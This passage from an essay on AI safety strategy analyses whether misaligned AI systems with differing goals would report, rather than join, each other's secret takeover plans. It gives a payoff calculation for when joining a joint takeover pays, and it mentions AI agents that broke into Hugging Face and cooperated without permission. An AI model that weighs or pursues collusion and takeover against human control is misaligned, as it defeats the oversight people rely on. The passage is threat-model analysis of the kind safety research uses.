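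Misaligned systems might still protect people if they had different goals and couldn't trust one another. In the earlier example, a system valued continuing to work under human control at 20, a takeover of its own at 100 and failure at 0. If another system invites it to join a secret joint takeover, and it values its share of a success at 30, it should accept only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. Below that, it does better to refuse, and better still to report the plan if people reward it for reporting.

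This protection would be weaker if the conspirators were more likely to succeed, or if they were copies of one model, which might share a goal and so not need to divide the gains. The agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated without permission. Systems from different companies might find it harder to agree, or to believe each other's promises about what would happen after they won. Yudkowsky and Soares object that people would have only one chance to find out whether such an arrangement worked. But people could at least test beforehand whether weaker systems report one another.

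A slower rise would make this kind of defence more likely to work. Several developers would have systems of similar ability, and banks, governments and power companies would have time to install them. In a fast explosion at one company, the only systems able to stop the newest model might be copies of it or closely related models. The company could give its best model to defenders before releasing it to anyone else, which would help them against attackers with older systems. But if that model were misaligned, the defenders would be giving it access to the systems they were trying to protect.
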